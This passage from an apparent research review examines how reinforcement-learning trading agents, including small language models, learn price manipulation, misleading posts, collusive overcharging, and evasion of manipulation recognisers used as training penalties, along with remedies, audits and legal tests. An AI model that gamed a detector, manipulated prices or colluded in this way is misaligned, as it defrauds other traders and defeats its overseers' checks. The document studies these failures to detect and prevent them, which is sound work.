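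The agent was a weak forecaster. In separate tests without posts, on nine securities, it made an average of $533 over the hour it had trained on and $20 over a later half-hour. The reader of its posts, however, was easy to fool because it followed a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust a source. Human readers can learn to do so, though not all of them do. The result shows that the reward encourages dishonest posts when somebody trades on them, but is a poor guide to how much money such posts would make in a real market.

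A designer who wants the agent to publish market commentary can have a separate model write it. That model uses public data, does not see the agent's position or take instructions from the trading policy, and is never trained on the trading reward. The trading agent then cannot choose which opinions are published.

### Exploiting traders who follow trends

An agent can also distort a price with real purchases and sales if other traders buy because the price has risen. Suppose each unit traded moves the price by 0.01. The agent buys ten units, which raises the price by 0.10, and trend followers then push it up by another 0.06. When the agent sells its ten units, the average sale price is 0.06 above its average purchase price. It makes 0.60, or 0.20 after paying a half-spread of 0.02 on each unit bought or sold. The price impact is linear, as Huberman and Stanzl require, but their theorem does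 not include the trend followers' delayed response.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied price manipulation with several informed speculators. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend followers and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means to do so. The speculators could profit by buying together until the price was too high and then selling together. In theory, this should fail for two reasons. Once the price is far too high, each speculator does better by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the speculators have little means of punishing one who abandons the plan.

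The trained speculators managed it anyway, without communicating. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which the asset's value rises, the speculators' purchases push the price well above it, and the price returns to the true value as they sell. The speculators profit at the trend followers' expense, and the price becomes more volatile. The strategy can also work in reverse when prices fall. According to Dou, the speculators converge on this strategy when trend following is strong, and they sustain it with rules that depend on whether the price crosses certain thresholds. The next section explains how such rules support collusion.

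These agents could plan because their training included a module for predicting how current trades would change later market conditions. Goldstein contrasts them with simpler Q-learning agents, which only react to past results and did not produce the same price path. A reviewer who finds no manipulation by a simple agent should therefore repeat the test after any upgrade that lets the agent plan further ahead. A simple agent may still manipulate prices, since Byrd's spoofing agent had no planning module.

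All of these agents traded in simulators. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall stressed that these were risks of possible future uses of trading agents and that he was not seeing them in the market. Goldstein considers the simulations credible guides to real markets because, unlike people in a laboratory, the algorithms don't know that they are in an experiment. But even if the algorithms behave the same way in real markets, their counterparties may not. A trend follower that repeatedly lost money to planned bubbles might change its strategy or run out of capital, and either would make bubbles less profitable.

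### Choosing among the remedies

The designer can value positions and trades at a price that the agent cannot move. In a simulator, the designer can get this price by running the same market twice with the same random numbers, once with the agent and once without it. The reward then credits each sale and charges each early purchase at the price available in the run without the agent.

The second and third agents from the opening section both bought at 100.10 and sold at 100.30. The second agent reacted to real news, so other traders would have raised the best offer to buy to 100.30 even without that agent, and it keeps its profit of 0.20. The third agent created false demand. Without its orders, the best offer to buy would have stayed at 99.90, so its reward for the round trip is −0.20. The method thus removes the gain from selling at a false price as well as the gain from a false mark. However,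 it doubles the amount of computation, and small differences between the runs can grow until the comparison is mostly noise.

A live market cannot be run a second time without the agent, so the reward needs another source for the price. A price from another exchange works if the agent cannot influence it. This rules out most exchanges trading the same asset, because arbitrage carries the agent's effect on the price from one exchange to the other. The reward could also value the agent's position some time after it stops trading. This works if the agent's effect on the price fades quickly, but the reward still includes the cash from trades made at the manipulated price.

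Forbidding actions is more reliable where the designer knows which ones to forbid. In Byrd's market, the agent that could not use standing orders or cancellations had a recogniser score of practically zero and earned only $112 a day less than the honest rule. A market maker could not accept that ban, since it has to cancel quotes when news arrives. Limits on order size, or a minimum time before cancellation, would be milder. But the longer a quote has to stay in the book, the more time faster traders have to trade against it, so the minimum time would probably lead to wider spreads for customers. A ban on cancelling also does not prevent misleading posts or purchases meant to attract trend followers.

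A learned penalty lets the agent cancel orders for good reasons and can cover patterns of manipulation that nobody has defined. Its quality depends on the examples it is trained on, and it suits a market maker better if they include plenty of honest market making, which Byrd's did not.

Somebody still has to review the agent's complete record of orders, cancellations and messages, whatever the designer does in training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the safeguard received up to five earlier messages from the agent making a request, but not the messages that agent had received or the wider conversation. It flagged most suspicious requests instead of blocking them. In one scheme, it repeatedly blocked attempts to sell a token that the agents had promoted, but allowed a later request in a round when the token balance changed. Two people reviewed all 576 rounds for signs of such schemes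 and agreed on 563, so consistent review of a long record is possible. These agents had instructions to manipulate, so their schemes may have been easier to spot than ones that emerge from training.

Review comes too late for people who have already lost money, but it is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a kind of manipulation the designer had not thought of, provided the reviewer looks at who lost and why rather than only searching for familiar patterns.

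### When the agent learns to fool the recogniser

A penalty based on a recogniser's score can teach the agent to stop manipulating prices, or to manipulate them in a way the recogniser misses. Both lower the score, and the reward does not distinguish between them. The agent can learn the second behaviour without understanding the recogniser, because training favours whichever version of a harmful strategy happens to score lower.

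Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only prevent behaviour the recogniser can detect, and recommends using several recognisers together. This makes evasion harder, but an agent trained against all of them can still learn to exploit a weakness they share, such as a fixed window of 20 actions, which is too short to show a pattern that takes 200. Byrd also describes work in which Wang and Wellman trained a spoofer to disguise its orders as market making while training a detector to identify them. This method can produce a better recogniser, but only for the disguises the spoofer has found so far.

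The reviewer needs at least one manipulation recogniser that was not used to train the agent. If the training recogniser gives the agent a low manipulation score and the separate one gives it a high score, the agent has probably learned to evade the first. If the designer then adds the second recogniser to the reward, it is no longer independent, and the reviewer needs a new one.

It also helps to measure harm directly, through other traders' losses, without using a recogniser. In Byrd's experiment, the fast traders' losses raised doubts despite the low recogniser scores. This measure is harder to evade because an agent that makes money by misleading other traders has to leave some of them worse off. As with overcharging, the losses should be compared with what the same traders would lose to a benchmark market maker.

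Brunnermeier (2026) is more pessimistic about outside checks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, he argues that people can neither fully specify an AI agent's objectives in human terms nor verify them from outside, so misalignment becomes undetectable. This may be true of the agent's objectives, but its orders and their effects are easier to observe, at least in a simulator, where a reviewer can rerun the market without the agent. In a live market, the reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, and may be unable to distinguish a small distortion from ordinary price movements.

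### What counts as manipulation in law

Under US law on futures and other derivatives, a trader spoofs by placing an order to buy or sell with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. Guidance from the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, says that reckless trading does not meet this definition. Byrd points out that a learning agent can spoof by accident, which a person can hardly do under this rule, and that the agent's owner may not have broken the ban. The commission does enforce the ban, and in 2020 alone it filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one with a record settlement of $920 million.

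The owner may still be liable under other rules. A US regulation on fraud in commodity markets covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, and misleading posts about a share can be securities fraud. But each rule has its own conditions, and accidentally distorting a price is not enough by itself to violate any of them.

European Union law is based more on effects. The Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Its examples include cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. Intent matters mainly in criminal law, where EU countries must make serious manipulation a crime if it is intentional.

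Intent tests and effects tests both have trouble with large buy orders, which persuade traders who watch the order book that demand is high, whether or not the owner wants the shares. An agent that has learned to exploit this reaction may escape an intent test because nobody can show that anyone meant to cancel, while an honest investor with a large order may have to explain it under an effects test. Goldstein argues that regulators may need to move away from evidence of intent and communication, since his simulated speculators produced bubbles with neither. They made real purchases and placed no false orders, so a ban on spoofing would not obviously cover them.

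A reward has to be based on how an order affected the price, because the training program can't calculate the intent behind it. Intent becomes relevant for the firm once it has test results. If the firm sees its agent profit from orders that the agent nearly always cancels, and then puts it into a live market unchanged, the firm will find it much harder to argue that the spoofing was an accident.

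## Checking whether agents that learn together overcharge

An agent rewarded for profit has a strong reason to undercut its rivals. In the information example, the competitive half-spread is 0.20. If two agents both quote a half-spread of 0.35, they share the customers and each earns an average of 0.075 per arriving trader. If one of them moves to 0.34, it wins every customer and earns 0.14. But when both agents are still learning, each one's results depend on what the other is trying, and the pair can settle on high prices because neither learns that undercutting is more profitable.

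Colliard and colleagues tested the same learning algorithm against a fixed rival and against another learning agent. Against a rival that always charged 5.0, the agent most often settled on 4.9, one price step lower. When two such agents learned together, they ended up sharing the customers at an average price of about 5.0, while the competitive price was 2.68. A reviewer who tested the agent only against a fixed rival would have concluded that it competed well.

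### Computing the markup

The markup is the half-spread that the agents quote minus the competitive half-spread. In the information example, agents that quote 0.35 have a markup of 0.15. To measure the markup, a reviewer trains many groups of agents from different random starts, switches off their random experiments, and records the best quote available to customers. The reviewer needs many groups because those with the same reward can settle on quite different prices.

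Prices move in ticks, so a small markup can be consistent with competition. Two agents that share customers at a markup of *m* each earn *m*/2 per trade, and one that undercuts by a tick earns *m* minus the tick. Undercutting is more profitable only if *m* is larger than two ticks. Competition could therefore explain at most 0.02 of the 0.15 if the tick is 0.01, and at most 0.10 if the tick is 0.05.

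The reviewer also has to recalculate the benchmark whenever the market changes. *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2024) computes competitive half-spreads for an asset with two equally likely values. The half-spread is 0.16 when the values are 2 apart, 0.68 when they are 4 apart and 3.02 when they are 8 apart.

### Market makers that learn by trial and error

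In the main experiment by Colliard and colleagues, clients arrive one at a time and each wants to buy one unit of an asset. The asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. Each client values it at its true worth plus a personal amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The client buys from the cheapest market maker if the price is no higher than that valuation. Clients buy more often when the asset is worth 4, so the market makers face adverse selection.

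The two market makers know only that they must choose among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9. Each keeps an estimate of the profit from every price and usually quotes the price with the highest estimate. After each client, it updates the estimate for the price it has just used:

*new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × profit from this client*.

Sometimes it quotes a random price instead. It does this almost always at the start but less than 2% of the time after 50,000 clients, so it tries each price at random about 90 times in all. The researchers carried out 1,000 runs of a million clients each.

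In every run, the two agents finished at the same price, which was above the competitive price of 2.68. That price averaged 4.97, with a standard deviation of 0.73 between runs. Prices fell over roughly the first 20,000 clients and then levelled off. The half-spread, which is what clients pay for the service, averaged 2.97, more than four times the competitive 0.68. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) describes the agents' prices as sometimes almost twice the competitive level, a smaller ratio because the prices include the asset's own average value of 2.

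The overcharge looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. At a price of 5.0, the agents are 60% of the way from the competitive price to the price a monopolist would choose, but together they earn 87% of a monopolist's profit. They make 2.10 per trade, less than their markup of 2.32 over the competitive price, because the clients who still buy at 5.0 are more likely to be buying an asset worth 4. Only 29% of clients buy, compared with 45% at the competitive price, and neither the markup nor the profit per trade includes the loss to clients who no longer buy.

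The number of agents makes a large difference. In a 2022 version of the experiment, Colliard and colleagues allowed only whole-number prices and used 200,000 clients per run.

| Number of agents | Price in theory | Price the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 (monopoly) | 6.16 on average |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 in over 60% of runs, 6 in about 20%, 4 in 6%, never 3 |
| 10 | 3 | Close to competitive |

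The agent that worked alone charged too little, so the algorithm has no general bias towards high prices. The mistake cost it little, since a price of 6 earns within 1% of the monopoly profit. In theory, two market makers are enough for full competition, and adding more should change nothing. In the experiments, the markup shrank gradually as the number of market makers grew and came close to zero only with ten.

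### Why the agents stop undercutting

The profit an agent observes from one client is a poor guide to the average profit from a price. *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) gives a small example with a rival that always charges 3.1. The agent can match the rival or charge 3.0, which earns more on average. To keep the example short, each new result counts for half of the estimate. The agent first sells at 3.0 and then at 3.1, both times when the asset is worth 0. Its estimate rises to 1.5 for the first price and about 1.55 for the second. Next it sells at 3.0 when the asset is worth 4, loses 1.0, and lowers its estimate for 3.0 to 0.25. The agent now prefers 3.1, and it will not correct its low estimate for 3.0 until it tries that price again.

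Results in the main experiment are just as noisy. An agent that undercuts from 5.0 to 4.9 earns nothing from about 70% of clients, 0.9 from 21% and 4.9 from 8%. The table shows what an agent gains by undercutting a rival by 0.1, given the demand in that experiment. The last column shows how many clients the agent would need for that gain to be twice the standard error of its average profit.

| Price both agents charge | Profit per client, each | Profit after undercutting | Gain | Clients needed |
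|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 85 |
| 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 170 |
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 460 |
| 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 11,000 |

As prices fall, the gain from undercutting shrinks while the noise stays about the same. The agents make about 90 random attempts at each price, and they stall at around 5.0, where 85 clients would be enough to detect the gain. These numbers are close partly by luck, because agents also choose prices non-randomly and their rival keeps changing its price. But the table shows why the first price cuts happen quickly and the last ones may never happen.

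Longer training alone would not solve this. Because each new result gets a weight of 0.01, an estimate is never more precise than a plain average of about 200 clients, no matter how many the agent has served. Two hundred clients are too few to detect reliably that undercutting pays at 3.5.

Colliard and colleagues also use noise to explain their most surprising result, which is that the agents earned more per trade when clients' purchases carried no information about the asset. Clients in this version of the market were just as likely to buy at any given price, but the agents lowered their prices by less than their costs fell. Colliard and colleagues point out that profits from undercutting vary more without informed clients, with a variance of 2.93 instead of 1.81 at a price of 4.9. But they acknowledge that the average gain from undercutting is larger too. For a cut from 5.0 to 4.9, it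 is 0.42 instead of 0.29, which slightly more than makes up for the extra noise. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the larger markup. Agents would also earn more per trade without informed clients if they stopped cutting at roughly the same price whatever their costs were.

The effect of more varied clients also has more than one possible explanation. As the standard deviation of clients' personal valuations rises from 3 to 7, the competitive half-spread falls from 1.24 to 0.47, yet the agents' half-spread rises. Profits become noisier, as the learning explanation requires, but clients also become less sensitive to price, which would lead a monopolist to charge more as well. Discussing the work of Colliard and colleagues, Carole Gresse noted that spreads that widen with volatility and with varied demand look like compensation for inventory risk. These agents carry no inventory from one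 client to the next and have no penalty for risk in their reward, so any apparent aversion to risk must come from the way they learn.

Two further experiments suggest where a reviewer should look for the largest markups. In one, the agents served two clients before learning the asset's value and could set a new price after seeing whether the first client bought. After a purchase, the competitive price rises from 2.8 to 3.4, but the agents raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80, so the markup grew from 2.0 to 2.4. They had less practice in this situation because fewer than half of first clients bought. A reviewer who checks only the average over all situations can miss high markups in the rare ones.

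In the other experiment, the researchers changed the asset's volatility for 1,000 clients after training. When they increased the gap between the asset's two possible values from 4 to 7, the agents widened their half-spread from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients. When they reduced the gap to 1, the agents did not react. An agent switches to another price when higher costs make its current one less profitable, but it has no reason to try another when lower costs make the current one more profitable. The markup is therefore worth measuring again after costs have fallen.

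### Dealers who compete without winning every client

In the market above, the agent with the best quote wins every client and no agent is averse to holding a position, so the competitive benchmark is zero profit. Bond and currency dealers usually face a different market. *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) models one in which clients ask several dealers for quotes, and a better quote makes a dealer more likely to win the trade but doesn't guarantee it. Each dealer pays a running cost for its inventory and chooses a buying and a selling quote for every position it might hold.

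Cont and Xiong treat this as a game and define two benchmarks. Competition is a Nash equilibrium, in which no dealer can gain by changing its own quotes alone. Collusion is a Pareto optimum, in which no dealer can gain without making another worse off. They let each dealer learn with its own neural network, without sharing any information. The learned spreads were significantly above the competitive ones. Inventory costs can't explain the difference, because the competitive benchmark already includes them.

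A simplified version of the inventory example shows how to use both benchmarks. Suppose there are two risk-neutral dealers, and each one's fill rate is proportional to

*exp(−1.5 × own distance from the mid-price + 0.5 × rival's distance)*.

A dealer that takes its rival's quote as given does best by quoting at a distance of 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the two dealers chose their quotes together, they would both quote 1/(1.5 − 0.5), or 1.00. Agents that have learned to quote 0.80 have a markup of 0.13 over the competitive quote, which is 40% of the way to the collusive quote.

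To measure the fill decay for this benchmark, the reviewer should vary one agent's quotes while holding the other's fixed. If both agents widen their quotes together, each one's fill rate decays at only 1 per unit of distance, and the single-dealer formula gives the collusive distance of 1.00 as the benchmark.

### Informed traders who hold back

Agents that trade on private information can also limit competition by trading less. In the earlier example of Kyle's market, the asset is worth 101, the price starts at 100 and each unit bought raises it by 0.05. A single informed trader orders 10 units. If there are two informed traders, the price impact stays the same and each does the best it can given the other's order, both order 6.67 units and expect a profit of 2.22. If both order only 5 units, each expects 2.50. But a trader whose rival orders 5 can expect 2.81 by ordering 7.5, which leaves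 the rival with 1.88. Competition therefore normally prevents the two from keeping their orders at 5 units each.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained informed speculators with Q-learning in a repeated version of this market. They added investors who know nothing about the asset's value and buy more when the price is low, and a market maker who weighs the cost of holding inventory against errors in the price. The speculators could see only the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. In many conditions, they earned more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways.

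One way speculators can collude is through a price trigger. They trade modestly as long as the price stays near the level that modest trading would produce. If the price moves far from that level, they take this as a sign that one of them ordered too much, and they all trade aggressively, which lowers everyone's profit. This works only if noise traders don't move the price so much that they hide an excessive order, and if prices respond weakly enough to informed trading that restraint is worth the profit it protects. Dou and colleagues proved that fully rational speculators cannot sustain this arrangement when noise trading is heavy or when prices track the asset's value closely.

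In those conditions, the trained speculators held back for another reason. Profit varies more on a large order than on a small one. If noise trading in the example moves the price with a standard deviation of 0.5, the profit from an order of 7.5 units has a standard deviation of 3.75, twelve times the 0.31 gained by ordering 7.5 instead of 5. If large orders do badly a few times, the agent drops them and never finds out that it was unlucky. If they do well, the agent keeps using them until the good luck averages out, and may still drop them after a later bad run. Volatile strategies therefore tend to disappear, and all the speculators become too cautious.

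| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Light noise trading and prices that track value loosely | Heavy noise trading or prices that track value closely |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less excess profit | More excess profit |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | More excess profit | Little effect |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore information about value | Noise traders |

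A reviewer with a simulator can change the amount of noise trading, retrain the agents and see whether their excess profit rises or falls. The result affects the choice of remedy, because better learning would weaken the bias but might make punishment more effective.

### Whether this is collusion

Researchers use the word "collusion" for different things. Tacit collusion usually means that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Colliard and colleagues rule it out because the market makers they trained see no past prices, so they cannot recognise or punish a rival that undercuts them. Dou and colleagues apply the word to both of the routes they identify, though they call the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Cont and Xiong apply it to spreads above the competitive benchmark.

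The narrower use of "collusion" is better. Colluding firms give up a short-term gain to protect a larger one, whereas an agent with a learning bias would gain immediately by competing harder but has not learned to. Calling this failure collusion suggests a coordinated plan that does not exist. A half-spread of 0.35 costs customers the same whether or not the agents collude, so a reviewer can report the markup without first deciding which is happening. The markup alone does not show whether the agents sustain it by threatening retaliation. To test for that, the reviewer can force one agent to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

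In practice, real firms might not use agents like these. Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets"*, points out that a well-informed human would always beat them in this market, so nobody would have a reason to choose them. He also warns that such algorithms can be sensitive to their starting point and to the list of actions they may take. In partial reply, Colliard and colleagues found that a human dealer who looks ahead would not keep undercutting the agent, since that would set off price cuts that leave neither with a profit. The human would do better to encourage high prices and take most of the gains. This makes overcharging more durable than it first appears, but does not explain why the firm using the agent would keep it.

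The agents also learn slowly. A million clients were too few for them to learn to compete, and HEC Paris suggests that this might take billions of trades, during which a real market would change many times. This makes any prediction about exact prices less reliable. Real agents could still fail to compete, because a changing market gives them even less time to discover that undercutting is profitable.

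Another doubt arises because Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings. They say that this helps both routes but isn't necessary for either. They expect firms to keep using similar, simple algorithms, because a firm that adopted a better one would push its rivals to do the same until nobody made much profit. This argument assumes that firms foresee that reaction and care more about it than about the profit they could make in the meantime. Identical algorithms also don't always lead to excess profits. Yang reports, in unfinished work with Dou, Goldstein and Li, that identical machines learning from prices converge to a standard theoretical equilibrium, in which traders learn correctly and each allows for its own effect on the price.

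Evidence from real markets is suggestive at best. Brogaard and Garriott studied Canadian shares and found that spreads fell gradually as more high-frequency market makers entered, as they do in the simulations. The simplest theory of price competition predicts no further fall after the second firm. But real firms differ in speed, costs and willingness to hold inventory, and any of these differences could also explain the gradual fall.

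### More agents and more varied ones

Adding agents strengthens the incentive to undercut. In the main experiment by Colliard and colleagues, an agent that shares the clients at 5.0 with one rival gains 0.29 per client by moving to 4.9. With nine rivals, it starts with a smaller share, so it gains 0.53. The larger gain is easier to detect through the noise, which is consistent with the fall in markups as the number of agents grew. A designer who trains only two agents together may therefore overestimate the markup in a market with many independent firms. But ten copies of one supplier's agent are not equivalent to ten independent firms if they share information or learn from pooled results.

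Pairing agents that give different weights to new results also helps reduce overcharging. The table below shows the average prices Colliard and colleagues report for pairs of agents, with identical agents on the diagonal.

| Weight on each new result | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.73 | 4.81 | 4.01 |
| 0.01 | 4.81 | 5.03 | 4.40 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 4.40 | 4.15 |

Every mixed pair charged less than the average of the two corresponding identical pairs, and two of the three mixed pairs charged less than both. Training an agent only against copies of itself can therefore overstate the markup it would charge against different rivals. Mixed pairs still overcharged, since even the lowest price in the table is far above 2.68.

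### Smaller ticks

A smaller tick makes undercutting cheaper, since an agent can win every customer by giving up less on each trade. According to Colliard and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) found that a smaller tick reduces the scope for collusion. But when Colliard and colleagues later reduced the tick from 1.0 to 0.1 without changing how much the agents experimented, the average spread rose. It fell only slightly when they reduced the tick further.

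The likely reason is that a smaller tick leaves more prices to learn about. With a tick of 1.0, the agents try each of 13 prices at random about 960 times, while with a tick of 0.01, they try each of 1,399 prices about nine times. When Colliard and colleagues increased experimentation to keep the number of tries per price constant, smaller ticks did lower spreads. The two sets of results are also not directly comparable, because Cartea, Chang and Penalva's market has no adverse selection and its dealers' services are not perfect substitutes. An exchange that reduces its tick cannot count on firms to retrain their agents, so it should test agents both with and without retraining.

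### Better experiments and more feedback

More experimentation reduces the markup. Colliard and colleagues found that, with a weight of 0.01 on new results, slowing the decline in random pricing to a sixteenth of its usual speed lowered the average price from 5.03 to 4.11. The price fell to 4.10 when only one of the two agents experimented more, so a single better learner can push its rival's price down. In a separate test, both agents kept trying random prices 5% of the time and weighted all past results equally. Their prices were much more competitive, but still above the benchmark because each agent kept changing the conditions that the other was learning about.

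Experimenting with real customers is expensive because many of the prices tried are bad. A simulator is cheaper. It has each client's valuation and the rivals' quotes, so it can calculate what every other price would have earned from the same client. The agent can then update all 139 estimates at once instead of one. If the rival's price stayed at 3.0 and the agent gave equal weight to a million clients, its estimates would have a standard error of about 0.001, easily small enough to detect the 0.02 gain from undercutting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared the two methods in a simulated market for goods and found that prices were much closer to competitive when agents also learned from actions they had not taken. In live trading, this feedback is incomplete. A dealer can infer that a client who buys at 5.0 would also have bought at 4.9, but rarely knows why another client left without buying.

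Some algorithms also come with a mathematical guarantee that, in the long run, their average profit will be at least what the best single price would have earned against the same clients and rivals. Two agents with this guarantee cannot settle permanently at 5.0, because each would earn 0.30 per client when 4.9 would have earned 0.59. The same argument rules out every fixed price at which undercutting would raise profit, which leaves only 2.7 and 2.8 in this market. It does not rule out prices that keep moving around a high average, and the guarantee may take longer to hold than the agent is in use. A reviewer still has to measure the markup, but can also calculate how much each agent would have gained by switching to one fixed price. A large gain shows that the agent could have earned more against its rivals.

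A firm may have little reason to make these improvements. When Colliard and colleagues let one dealer change its agent's settings, no alternative raised that dealer's profit by a statistically significant amount, even after 1,000 runs. An agent that learns to undercut wins more clients at first, but its rival eventually lowers its price too, and both then earn less. A firm that chooses settings by comparing profits, without looking at the markup, could therefore keep an agent that overcharges.

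## Finding out whether overcharging is enforced by punishment

Agents that overcharge because they learned badly need better training. But if agents overcharge because each would punish a rival for undercutting, the designer has to change something that punishment depends on, such as the weight the reward gives to later profit, what each agent can see of its rivals' past quotes, or the rivals it trains against.

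The reviewer can tell the two cases apart by forcing one agent to undercut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, turned this test into a full audit. They applied it to Q-learning agents, small language models trained by reinforcement learning, and larger prompted models. The agents either traded in Kyle's market or set prices in a game between two firms with similar products.

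### What two informed traders could earn

The audit needs a competitive benchmark and a cartel benchmark, meaning what the agents would do if they acted as one monopolist. Let each informed trader in Kyle's market order β units per unit of difference between the asset's value and the starting price. This β is the trader's intensity. With σᵥ = 1, the first trader's expected profit is

*β₁·[1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)]*.

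If each trader maximises its own profit given the other's intensity, both choose an intensity of 1/(3λ) and earn 1/(9λ). A cartel maximises the sum of the two profits, so each member chooses 1/(4λ) and earns 1/(8λ). The cartel profit is therefore 9/8 of the competitive profit.

When noise trading also has a standard deviation of 1, a lone informed trader's best intensity is 1. With two competing traders, the market maker sets λ at √2/3, or 0.47. At that λ, each trader's intensity is 0.71 if they compete and 0.53 if they act as a cartel.

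### An audit worked by hand

Suppose two trained agents both trade at 0.53. The reviewer copies the running market, including the agents' memories and every random draw still to come. In the copy, the reviewer forces one agent to trade at 0.80 for one period, its most profitable intensity while the rival stays at 0.53. The original and the copy then both continue. The table gives the deviating agent's profit as a multiple of one period's competitive profit, assuming the agent returns to 0.53 afterwards.

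| | Original market | Copy, rival stays at 0.53 | Copy, rival trades at 0.71 for one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the deviation | 1.125 | 1.266 | 1.266 |
| Next period | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.938 |
| Gain from deviating, with the next period weighted by 0.95 | – | +0.14 | −0.04 |

In the middle column, the rival doesn't respond and the deviation is profitable, so the rival isn't enforcing the low intensity. In the last column, the rival raises its intensity by 0.18 and the deviation loses money. One period of competitive trading is enough to punish the deviation. A rival that responded by trading competitively forever would deter any agent that values the next period's profit at more than 0.529 times the current period's.

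Noise trading moves an agent's profit in a single period by about as much as the whole competitive profit, which is several times the 0.14 at stake, so both markets need the same random draws. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so Tran and Yu gave both copies the same random seeds. Without any deviation, the copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98% of calls when they ran the model themselves, but in 23 to 45% when they used OpenAI's service. The mismatches widened the margins of error but did not bias the results.

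A rival may also respond to a price cut without meaning to punish it. In the pricing game, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. A rival that only wants the most profit this period will lower its own price by about 43% of the cut. The firm that cut its price gains 0.18 of a period's competitive profit if the rival ignores the cut, gains roughly nothing if the rival follows by 43% for one period, and loses 0.24 if the rival matches the cut in full. Only a response larger than the 43% baseline is evidence of punishment. The baseline differs between markets. Where the best quote wins every customer, as in Glosten and Milgrom's market, an ordinary competitor would match the whole cut and go a tick further.

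### Checks on the audit itself

Tran and Yu ran the same tests on agents that could not be colluding, such as a trader without rivals or an agent told to care only about the current period. If these placebos also hold back, fear of punishment isn't the explanation.

The researchers also changed the scale of the market. Multiplying every price and cost in the pricing game by ten, or doubling the volume of noise trading, leaves any equilibrium at the same point between the competitive and cartel benchmarks, but it changes where a fixed habit falls relative to them. Suppose two traders always trade at an intensity of 1. With twice the usual noise trading, the competitive intensity is 1.41 and the cartel intensity is 1.06, so the pair looks like a cartel. With the usual amount, the competitive intensity is 0.71, so the same pair looks more aggressive than competitive traders would be.

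Finally, they tested the audit on agents instructed to punish. It detected the punishment when traders could see each other's orders. When traders saw only the total order flow, they mistook noise for cheating, traded more than they had agreed to, and showed no significant response to a real deviation. Punishment is hard to organise in a market where rivals' orders are hidden, even for agents instructed to do it.

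### Q-learning agents

In the pricing game, when a rival cut its price, Q-learning agents cut theirs by 1.30 times as much in the next period, and the rival's cut lost money. The agents also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they seem to react to any departure from the usual price.

In Kyle's market, similar agents moved 86% of the way from the competitive trading intensity to the cartel intensity, but punishment did not keep them there. When one agent deviated, its rival did not respond, and the deviation gained 23% of one period's competitive profit. Agents that valued only the current period held back even more. When the agents also learned from orders they had not placed, they traded at the competitive intensity. The cause was therefore the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described for speculators.

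Dou and colleagues found price triggers in markets with little noise trading. In Tran and Yu's version of such a market, rivals responded to a deviation, but too weakly to deter it, since the deviating agent still gained about 1% of a period's profit. An agent that punishes only large or repeated deviations could pass this test, so the reviewer should try deviations of several sizes and durations.

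### What small language models learned from their rivals

The pricing game has a cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, against different rivals and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one run for each kind of training. Gains are summed over nine periods and given as multiples of one period's competitive profit.

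| Rival in training | Usual price of the two copies | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A program that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A program that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| The same cheating program, with only current profit rewarded | 1.50 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

In self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself, the agent learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever the other firm did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, it still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup over cost was now 4.73. In Kyle's market, the agent learned through self-play the habit of trading at an intensity of 1. Agents that valued only the current period learned much the same habits in both markets.

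Against the program that copied the agent's last price, the agent learned to keep its price high, because the program would match any cut one period later. But the program never cut first, so the agent never practised responding to a cut. Two copies of the agent therefore both charge 2.00, and either could profit by undercutting the other.

The cheating program charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. The agent learned to match the cuts, which was immediately profitable. When the agent was paired with a copy of itself, this habit punished price cuts. The second and third pairs in the table charge the same price and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by price and profit alone.

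Enforcement was neither common nor strong. Copies enforced a high price in four of the nine runs against the cheating program, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Other language models trained against the same program enforced a high price in three of nine runs. In the Qwen3-0.6B pairs, price cuts of 20% lost money, but cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable even when the rival matched them. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both firms gain when they both lower their prices slightly.

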